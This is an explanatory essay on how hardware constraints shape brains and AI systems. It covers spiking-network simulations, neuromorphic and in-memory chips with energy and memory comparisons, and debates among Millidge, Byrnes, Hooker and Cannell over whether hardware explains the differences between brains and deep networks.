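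Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*, measured how long each part of the simulation takes for a smaller network. The network covers a square millimetre of cortex from each of 32 areas related to vision, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. On 32 GPUs, one per area, simulating a second of realistic activity took 15.3 seconds. Communication between GPUs, including waiting at the barrier after each step, took 8 of those seconds.

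A 16-gigabyte GPU could hold at most one area, which is about 21 bytes per synapse, compared with half a byte for a 4-bit weight. The other bytes mostly hold addresses, delays and working space. At 21 bytes each, the cortex's 150 trillion synapses would fill about 11,000 Rubins, over four times the earlier estimate for compact weights and addresses.

The same model took 47.9 seconds on 32 CPU machines, including 29.7 seconds for communication. The CPU program spreads neighbouring neurons across all the machines to even out the work. The GPU program keeps each area together, which reduces communication because many spikes never leave the chip. The same arrangement saves wire in the cortex.

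Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, scaled a spiking network to 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. GPU memory limits the size of these networks. Storing some of the spike-routing tables in CPU memory makes room for more neurons but slows the simulation. The team calculates that Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

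In *CerebroSim*, a Chinese team (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has since simulated that many synapses without GPUs. They ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer, which uses CPUs with some high-bandwidth memory. The simulation sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, only about 1% of those nodes' peak. Memory access was the main limit on delivering spikes. Messages between processes also averaged only 357 bytes, while the network's links need packets of several kilobytes to approach full speed.

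Feng and colleagues got around the second problem by using the delays in the model's axons, the same kind of delays that make a large brain slow. A spike takes 76 steps on average to reach its target, so the program can hold it back, bundle it with others going the same way, and send them during later calculations. This uses the supercomputer's links efficiently and made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

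| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiddia and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | Communication, memory capacity |
| Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | Memory capacity, communication |
| Lu, Du and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Memory capacity and access, communication |
| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 CPU nodes | Memory access and capacity, small messages |

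Simulations with more realistic neurons can have far fewer neurons on each node. RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer, which also uses CPUs. According to Feng and colleagues, the simulation ran on 145,728 nodes, or about 60 neurons per node, compared with 4.7 million per node on LineShine.

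### Recomputing connections instead of storing them

If memory is scarce and arithmetic circuits are idle, a program can calculate the connections whenever it needs them. *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020) did this for the macaque model. The method works because a computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed.

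1. Each neuron has its own seed.
2. When the neuron fires, the GPU uses the seed to generate a list of target neurons and weights.
3. The GPU adds the weights to the targets' inputs and discards the list.
4. The next time the neuron fires, the same seed produces the same list.

All 24 billion synapses then fitted on a single GPU. Storing their weights alone, at four bytes each, would have taken 97 gigabytes. The simulation ran up to 35% faster than an earlier one that used more than 1,000 supercomputer nodes. Feng and colleagues use a similar method, which cut memory use to 22% of the original in a test on a small part of their model.

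Replacing memory with arithmetic suits a GPU because arithmetic takes less time and energy than memory access. It has no obvious counterpart in tissue, where a connection has to exist before a spike can use it. But the method works only if the connections follow a statistical rule and never change. As Tiddia and colleagues point out, a synapse that has learned something holds information that isn't in the seed, so the program has to store it. The whole-brain simulations in the table also have fixed synapses, so they can't learn, though they reproduce some of the activity of a brain at rest.

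### A language model on an event-driven chip

Intel's Loihi 2, an event-driven chip, has 120 small cores, each with its own memory for the weights and states of its neurons. A core updates its neurons and sends any outputs as messages to the cores that need them. The cores still synchronize at a barrier at the end of every step, so the chip needs more coordination than brain tissue does.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on Loihi 2. The model suits the chip unusually well. Its weights take only three values, so additions replace most multiplications. It also uses recurrence instead of attention, so its state is small and fixed in size and can stay in the cores.

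The researchers ran one block of the model on a chip and estimated the complete model's performance. The table compares the chip with an H100 and with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. All figures are for one 16,000-token text at a time.

| Hardware and model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: joules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
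|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model (estimated) | 41.5 | 0.4 | 6,600 | 3.7 |
| H100, same design | 13.5 | 9.8 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| H100, transformer of the same size | 20.9 | 8.2 | 60,500 | 3.8 |
| Jetson, transformer with 400 million weights | 12.8 | 1.2 | 1,440 | 11.5 |

Running the same network design, Loihi uses about 1/24 as much energy as the H100 to generate a token, but about four times as much to process a token from a long prompt. With a 500-token prompt, Loihi uses less energy for processing too. This pattern was predicted, because only the GPU has to fetch the weights, and it can share each fetch among the prompt's tokens.

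The size of Loihi's advantage in generating text is much less convincing, because the H100 ran far more slowly than its memory bandwidth allows. At 16 bits each, 370 million weights take up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in about 0.2 milliseconds. That would allow over 4,000 tokens per second, but the H100 produced only 13 or 21. Chen's measurements imply that an H100 can generate roughly 60 tokens per second with a model 20 times as large. Much of the gap probably comes from launching many small kernels and from software not tuned for this case. The Jetson is a fairer comparison. Loihi used about a third as much energy as the Jetson for long texts and about half as much for short ones.

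Some of the remaining gain comes from the model itself. On six language tests, the three-valued model averaged 39.6%, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for a newer, better-trained one with 500 million weights. Choosing a design that fits the chip lowered accuracy, but converting the model to Loihi's number formats did not.

Zero weights also save less than they would in a brain. About 35% of the model's weights are zero, but storing only the nonzero weights, with their addresses, would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing the full table. Loihi therefore has to store the zeros, though it can skip the calculations that use them. Normalising a layer takes extra neurons that receive input from every unit in the layer, because no core has access to all the activations.

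SpiNNaker2, from a project that began at the University of Manchester, takes a more general approach. Each chip has about 150 ordinary processor cores and a network designed for small messages. In 2023, Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues used one chip to run a small recurrent language model whose units send a signal only when they pass a threshold. Their test showed that the approach works, but the model was far too small to compare with current AI.

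### Weights beside the arithmetic, or built into it

IBM's NorthPole is a more conventional AI chip. It has no external memory and keeps all the weights in 224 megabytes of on-chip memory, most of it spread among 256 cores. IBM reported in 2023 that NorthPole used 25 times less energy to classify each image than a V100, a GPU made with similar manufacturing technology.

In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion 4-bit weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The system generated a new token for each text in under a millisecond and was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU in the comparison. Low precision and a small model made this possible. At the same number of weights per card, a model with 100 billion weights would need over 500 cards. Groq and Cerebras make the same trade-off between speed and model size, with faster and larger memories.

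Analog in-memory chips go further and let the memory do the multiplication. Each weight is the conductance $G_{ij}$ of a tiny device where an input wire crosses an output wire. Applying a voltage $V_j$ to each input wire produces a current on each output wire:

$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\,V_j$$

The physics of this circuit computes the matrix product described at the beginning, much as currents add up in a dendrite. The device can be a single transistor that holds its weight as trapped charge. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (Hasler and Marr, 2013) describes one that keeps its charge for ten years with very little drift and can change its own weight according to simple learning rules.

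In 2023, another IBM team transcribed speech using analog chips whose devices store weights in a material that switches between a glassy and a crystalline state. A model with 45 million weights used more than 140 million devices across five chips. One chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule.

A Rubin GPU reaches about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at its listed peak, so IBM's analog chip isn't more efficient when the GPU has a large batch. For a single input, the energy needed to fetch each weight from HBM3e limits a GPU to about 0.15 trillion operations per joule, around 1/80 of the analog chip's figure. IBM's chip uses much older manufacturing technology than Rubin, so newer analog chips might do better. But a model with 100 billion weights would need about 11,000 chips like IBM's, and noise and drift in the devices limit their precision.

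A chip can hold more weights if they never need to change. In February 2026, the startup Taalas announced a chip with an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, fixed in its circuits. Taalas claimed that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user and uses a tenth of the power of competing systems. A Rubin GPU needs 0.2 milliseconds to fetch 8 billion 4-bit weights from memory, which limits it to 4,800 tokens per second for a single text unless it guesses several tokens at once.

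The comparison is much less favourable to the Taalas chip when there are many users, because a Rubin can do enough arithmetic for about 2 million tokens per second in total, ignoring attention. Most of the Taalas chip's weights have only about three bits, which reduces the quality of its answers. Engineers can add small adjustments in ordinary memory, but a new model needs a new chip. Synapses can change, so the Taalas chip, though the fastest in this comparison, is the least like a brain in this respect.

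### GPUs against brain-like chips on a piece of cortex

Spiking networks ought to be the best case for brain-like chips. A standard test is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It has nearly a hundred thousand neurons, each with a realistic number of synapses, and produces about a billion synaptic events per simulated second. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected the results from many machines:

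| Hardware | Manufacturing process | Time per simulated second | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1 (2018) | 130 nanometres | 20 seconds | 4.4 microjoules |
| SpiNNaker 1 (2019) | 130 nanometres | 1 second | 0.60 microjoules |
| Two server CPUs (2022) | 7 nanometres | 0.67 seconds | 0.33 microjoules |
| RTX 4090, one GPU (2023) | 5 nanometres | 0.27 seconds | 0.074 microjoules |
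| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips (2023) | 28 nanometres | 0.05 seconds | 0.048 microjoules |

An ordinary gaming GPU was nearly four times as fast as SpiNNaker 1, a machine built to simulate spiking neural networks, and used about an eighth of the energy. Better software alone had already made SpiNNaker 20 times faster within a year. *Building on models* reports that the original version took hours to set up for minutes of simulation.

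SpiNNaker 1's chips are much older. Senk and colleagues found that the speed of CPUs and GPUs on this test rose roughly with the number of transistors that fit in a given area. If SpiNNaker improved in the same way, a modern version would beat every GPU in the table. This projection is optimistic because smaller transistors no longer reduce energy use as regularly. SpiNNaker2 uses a 22-nanometre process and should be about ten times as energy-efficient as its predecessor. It would then use 0.06 microjoules per event, only slightly less than the 2023 GPU.

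The neuroAIx system is better evidence for specialised hardware. Its chips can be reconfigured after manufacture, and the team designed the links between them for this kind of traffic. It beat the GPU on both measures despite its older manufacturing process. The GPU program launches four kernels for each simulated 0.1-millisecond step. Each launch takes 2.5 microseconds, so the launches alone take 10 microseconds, while neuroAIx completes the entire step in 5. The two systems received slightly different background input, which may affect the comparison a little.

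BrainScaleS, an analog machine, gives every neuron its own circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than real time, at about 0.012 microjoules per event, but so far it can run only a reduced version of the model. According to Tiddia and colleagues, such machines have trouble with realistic networks because they have too few synapses per neuron. The first full-size BrainScaleS design had room for 4 million neurons but only 250 synapses for each, and SpiNNaker works best at a similar ratio, while a cortical neuron has thousands. A flat chip that stores its weights beside the neurons therefore runs out of room for synapses long before neurons.

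The test itself may favour machines that couldn't run a learning brain. Senk and colleagues report that giving all the synapses between two groups of neurons the same average weight leaves the model's measured activity unchanged. A machine can therefore pass without storing individual weights, which a learning network would need.

All these machines use far more energy than tissue, which needs between 19 and 760 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per event. The RTX 4090 uses at least 97,000 times as much and processes about 3.5 billion events per second. At this measured rate, matching the cortex's 225 trillion events per second would take over 60,000 RTX 4090s, not counting communication between them. The estimate based on counting operations had suggested that a single Rubin could keep up with the cortex.

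The predictions about AI models held up fairly well. Chips that keep weights in place save energy on single inputs, but they lose much of their advantage when a GPU can batch its work, and they have trouble holding large models. The predictions about spiking networks were right about memory capacity and idle arithmetic, but too low on the time GPUs spend launching kernels and waiting for small messages. They also wrongly implied that a brain-like chip would usually be the best hardware for a brain-like network. Newer manufacturing and better software were enough to put a gaming GPU ahead of SpiNNaker 1, and only hardware designed around this particular network's traffic ran the full model faster.

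## How much of the difference between brains and AI systems hardware explains

In the blog post that describes brains as learning with a batch size of one, Beren Millidge argues that hardware causes most of the differences between brains and deep networks, while learning algorithms and the details of neurons matter much less. This is a stronger claim than saying that a network runs badly on unsuitable hardware, which can be true even if hardware did not shape its design. Millidge says in the post that the argument is deliberately overstated for effect.

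The argument runs as follows:

1. The same basic operations have very different costs in a brain and on a GPU.
2. Evolution and engineers both tend to keep designs that are cheap on the hardware they have.
3. Brains and deep networks do much the same thing underneath. Both are large, flexible networks that learn mostly by predicting their inputs.
4. So most of the visible differences, such as the brain's recurrence and AI's huge dense matrices, come from hardware.

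The measured energy and bandwidth figures leave little doubt that brains and GPUs face different hardware constraints. It is harder to show that those constraints shaped their designs. Evolution can only modify animals that already exist, so an awkward arrangement can last for hundreds of millions of years. In vertebrate eyes, light passes through several layers of cells before it reaches the ones that detect it. Octopus eyes evolved separately and have the detectors in front. Engineers can also keep a design because good software exists for it or because a rival has succeeded with it.

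### Charging artificial networks for wire and energy

Researchers can't rerun evolution with cheaper axons, but they can make an artificial network pay a brain's costs during training and see what changes. Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues did this in 2023, in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*. They gave each unit of a small recurrent network a position in a three-dimensional box. Training then reduced

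$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|\,D_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two units, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. $C_{ij}$ measures how easily signals can travel between the units by all routes, direct and indirect. The network therefore pays most for strong, long links between units that already communicate well.

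The task was to remember a goal's location through a delay, then choose whichever of two options was closer to it. The trained networks formed modules, which are groups of densely connected units, but kept short routes between any two units. Units with similar functions were close together, and many units responded to a mixture of goal and choice. All of these features are common in primate cortex.

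Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, found that spiking networks also become more modular under this penalty. Their networks had 100 recurrent units and learned to recognise spoken digits in English and German. The comparison networks, which were penalised for total connection strength but not for distance, also became modular during training, but less so. Penalising distance therefore strengthens modularity but isn't needed to produce it. The spiking networks weren't very good at the task either, since the study included any that got more than 45% right, when chance was 5%.

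Modules in the wiring don't guarantee that each module does its own job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 units and showed each module a different handwritten digit. To solve the task, the modules needed to share only one bit, about whether the digits were odd or even. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists, a standard measure of modularity is

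$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which can't exceed 0.5. The modules specialised only weakly even when $Q$ was above 0.4, which means that fewer than about 11% of the possible connections between them existed. Strong specialisation appeared only close to the maximum. It also depended on the inputs, and disappeared when the two digits were usually the same. Scarce wiring may explain why a brain has modules, but the division of labour between them depends partly on what the animal has to learn.

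Energy penalties have produced something closer to a learning strategy. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, showed a network handwritten digits in numerical order, with one unit for each of the 784 pixels. They trained it only to keep the total input to each unit close to zero:

$$a_t = W h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad L = \text{average of } |a_t|$$

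The network can't change the image $x_t$, so it learned to save energy by using its recurrent connections to predict the next image and cancel it out. Its predictions became sharper as each sequence went on.

The units also divided into types. About 17 carried predictions, and 552 responded differently when a digit was out of order. Removing the prediction units stopped the network from improving over a sequence, while removing the same number of other units had little effect. The split was much weaker in networks given colour photographs, which had 3,072 units but fewer than two prediction units on average.

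Cancelling an input is the same as predicting it with the sign reversed, so it isn't surprising that these networks predict. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that nothing in the objective required separate prediction and error units. The results also depended on which quantity the training minimized. Networks trained to minimize only their units' outputs, roughly the equivalent of spikes, used strong, blurry inhibition and made poor predictions. The model had one layer and no penalty for wiring, so it can't be used to test whether the cortex's hierarchy of areas comes from saving energy.

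These experiments are the most direct support for Millidge's second premise, because the researchers changed a constraint and the design changed with it. But the networks are tiny, and all of them learned by backpropagation. The experiments show that a brain's constraints can produce some of its features, but the same features may have other causes in real brains. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) examines whether a network learns better if it starts from the measured layout and activity of a real piece of cortex.

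### Does the cortex use the same learning algorithm?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, rejects the third premise. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Researchers have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do. If any of them were correct and complete, Byrnes argues, a simulation based on it could see, talk and invent things, but existing simulations are toy models.

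Byrnes guesses that an AI using the brain's algorithm could learn and think at a human level on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. If so, hardware explains little of the difference between brains and AI systems, because a GPU could run that algorithm if engineers found it.

Neuroscientists lack a complete theory of cortex, and the evidence on whether it approximates backpropagation is still thin, but this doesn't show that its algorithm is much better than existing ones. Even a simulation based on a correct theory could be unimpressive if it lacked the right scale or training data. The estimate of one gaming GPU also has a memory problem. A card with 24 gigabytes holds about a three-thousandth of the 75 terabytes needed to store a 4-bit number per synapse, so nearly all the information in synapses would have to be redundant for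 the estimate to hold.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but gives examples of some that did, such as wheels on suitcases. Byrnes thinks language models will probably help researchers look for the algorithm, but only in the way other research tools do.

Investors are also funding a search for the brain's core algorithm. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which summarises a Wired report, a company founded with the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon hopes to build AI that needs a tiny fraction of today's computation.

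Millidge's main evidence on the other side is that brains and trained networks often represent the same things in similar ways. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because quite different learning rules can reach nearly the same result. Predictive coding, for example, came within about a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet. The similarity may therefore come more from similar images than from a shared algorithm. Millidge could accept this, since the argument treats the exact learning rule as a detail. Millidge and Byrnes actually disagree about whether the cortex learns far more from each example than artificial networks do, and nobody has compared the two on the same experience.

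### Causes other than hardware

Even Millidge allows that one constraint on brains may have led to a different algorithm. A brain must learn from a single stream of experience, in which each moment resembles the last, without losing what it already knows. Artificial networks tend to forget old skills when they train on new data, so engineers shuffle the data and usually stop training before release.

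AI researchers disagree about how serious the lack of continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem", and that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem would be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

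Hardware partly explains why models don't learn separately from each user. If each user had a private version of a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights, a Rubin GPU could hold only five versions. Users could no longer share each fetch of the weights from memory, so the GPU's total output would fall from 175,000 tokens per second to 380. Storing each user's changes in a compact low-rank form would avoid most of this loss. But hardware doesn't explain forgetting, because a single model that learned from all its users could still serve them with the same weights, and it would still have to keep its old skills.

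Brains also start with structure that evolution supplied. A foal can stand within an hour or two of birth, and hunger and fear don't have to be learned from scratch. Language models usually start from random weights, and companies choose their goals, first predicting text and then giving answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Memory bandwidth doesn't explain these differences. But hardware arguably does explain why each brain has to learn again whatever the genome leaves out, since a parent can't copy its synapses into its young.

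Brains and AI systems also differ in their training data. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned from about 100 billion words, while an older person has encountered about 10 billion. The figure for the person is high, because it assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. But the person also takes in about five images per second. At roughly 100,000 bits each after compression, these add up to 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, a thousand times as much as GPT-3's text.

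Hardware made it possible to train GPT-3 on more text than a person could read in 600 years at five words a second. Engineers chose text because it was available in huge quantities, not because the hardware required it. A child can also learn about cause and effect by pushing a cup off a table to see what happens, which reading doesn't allow. A robot with a GPU could do the same, so hardware doesn't explain that difference either.

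### Did GPUs choose the winners?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989, but ordinary processors did too few operations at once to train deep ones. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs. Engineers had designed GPUs for graphics, so Hooker calls their suitability for neural networks a fluke.

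Millidge, writing partly in reply to Hooker, argues that the winning methods aren't arbitrary, because they adapt general principles of intelligence to whatever hardware exists, and that physical limits explain why GPUs and brains are the way they are. Both accounts fit the long wait for GPUs. But Hooker thinks some of the ideas that lost might have been better than the winners, whereas Millidge would expect other hardware to lead to similar abilities through different designs.

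The history of recurrent networks mostly supports Millidge's view, because they returned in a form that suits GPUs and could match transformers at predicting text. But DeltaNet, one of these recurrent networks, was worse than transformers at finding facts, so the two designs weren't fully interchangeable.

Hooker's best example is the capsule network, which was meant to recognise rotated objects and how their parts fit together. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Few people could therefore test at scale whether capsules were a good idea. Hooker admits that this is a general difficulty, because we rarely see how an unsuccessful idea would have done on hardware that suited it.

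Google's TPUs are weaker evidence than they first seem for Millidge's claim that physics determines the hardware. Their designers were free to ignore graphics and still built the chips around dense matrix multiplication. But they were building for networks that had already succeeded on GPUs, so chips and networks influenced each other.

Chipmakers design hardware partly around the models already in use. NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs have faster circuits than its Blackwell GPUs for the exponentials in softmax, which transformers use constantly, and the company designed its 72-GPU rack partly for mixture-of-experts models. Hooker reports that a new chip took two to three years and $30 to $80 million to design, and paid off only if it was used for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore optimise for models already known to work, which makes it harder for other kinds of model to compete.

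*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lock in transformers at the expense of text diffusion, in which a model drafts many tokens at once and then revises them. Text diffusion is a doubtful example because revising many tokens together uses each fetched weight more often than writing them one by one, which suits a GPU rather well.

The close fit between today's transformers and today's GPUs is therefore poor evidence that hardware shaped the choice of transformers. Better evidence is that GPUs were already good at dense parallel arithmetic before the first transformer was published, and that the transformer's inventors gave faster parallel training as one reason for the design.

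### Has AI become more like the brain?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell used the same economics to forecast that if the brain is close to the best that physics allows, efficient AI will have to become more like it, eventually running a human-level mind on brain-like chips at about 10 watts. The thermodynamic premise is shaky, but we can still compare the forecast with what has happened since 2022.

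Some changes in AI systems fit the hardware explanation well. Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights unused for each token, much as most neurons are not firing at any moment. Fast-weight layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of a complete record of earlier tokens, and several companies sell chips that hold their weights in SRAM next to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Other changes made AI systems less like brains. Companies run hundreds of texts through the same weights at once and copy whole models between data centres. Most large models keep at least some attention layers, which hold an exact record of the text. Test-time training became more efficient on GPUs when researchers updated the fast weights after thousands of tokens instead of after each one, which is less like what a brain does. Chips modelled on neurons still run only small language models.

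AI systems have become more like the brain where both face similar hardware constraints, such as the difficulty of sending data over long distances, and less like it where a GPU can easily do something that brain tissue can't, such as copying. This pattern supports Millidge's premise about hardware constraints better than it supports Cannell's forecast of general convergence.

The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Cannell gives no date for the 10-watt mind and already counts deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain, so almost any success of neural networks seems to confirm the forecast. A more specific estimate in the same post has done badly. Cannell extrapolated from GPT-3 that rough human parity on benchmarks would take slightly more than 10¹⁴ weights and a similar amount of data. By late 2026, AI had largely solved many benchmarks that were hard a year earlier. Companies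 rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but some strong open ones have about a trillion weights, a hundredth of Cannell's figure. The extrapolation left out reinforcement learning and long reasoning before an answer, which improve a model without adding weights.

Brain-like hardware may have better prospects in robots than in data centres, because robots have little power to spare and can rarely batch their inputs.

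### Counting brains in operations per second

Many forecasts of AI progress start from an estimate of how many operations the brain does per second and predict when computers will match it. The best-known estimate, from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cannell thinks this range is too wide, because 200 trillion synapses that each act about once every two seconds produce 10¹⁴ events per second, or at most 10¹⁵ operations per second if each event is worth up to ten operations.

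The number of chips that equal a brain depends mainly on which resource we count, so narrowing the range wouldn't settle it. The figures below are for one human cortex in real time.

| What we count | Amount | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events that actually happen | 225 to 600 trillion per second | 0.01 to 0.03 Rubins |
| Every synapse, 100 times a second | 15 quadrillion multiply-and-add pairs per second | 0.9 Rubins |
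| Storage for one 4-bit weight per synapse | 75 terabytes | 260 Rubins |
| Reading every weight 100 times a second | 7,500 terabytes per second | 390 Rubins |
| Storage for weights and full addresses | 710 terabytes | 2,500 Rubins |
| Spiking simulation at measured speed | 225 trillion events per second | over 60,000 RTX 4090s |

The RTX 4090 is older and weaker, but that explains only a small part of the more than millionfold gap. By arithmetic alone, a single chip has been enough for some time. Cannell already thought this was true of GPUs from 2021.

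The choice of resource also changes what a forecast means. Cannell estimated that NVIDIA's output in 2021 had the computing power of 5 million brains. If each network needs a thousand GPUs just to hold its weights, the same chips could store only about 5,000 different networks and run a thousand copies of each. Unlike 5 million people, the copies of each network would share the same memories, apart from whatever each copy was working on. This may hardly matter for answering routine questions, but it matters a lot for a forecast in which each copy counts as an independent mind.

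Training comparisons have a similar problem. Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. If a synaptic event counts as one multiplication and one addition, a cortex does that many in 13 to 33 years, so the model's training used about as much computation as a young adult's cortex has done since birth. The model knows far more facts than most young adults but is much worse at many other things. At the end of 2025, frontier models used about a thousand times as much computation, equivalent to 13,000 to 33,000 years of a cortex's activity.

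Part of that gap comes from hardware. A GPU running a dense copy of the cortex would also do the multiplications for silent neurons. At 100 steps a second, it would take about 500 years to use as much computation as training a frontier model, which is still about 20 times as long as a young adult has lived. The remaining difference could come from the learning algorithm, the data or what evolution built in, and some of the model's extra computation goes toward learning things that no person knows.

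The brain's operation count is therefore most useful as evidence that some algorithm can reach human ability with that much arithmetic, given enough memory and fast enough access to it. Forecasters can't use it to predict when anyone will find such an algorithm, or how much more arithmetic existing algorithms will need.
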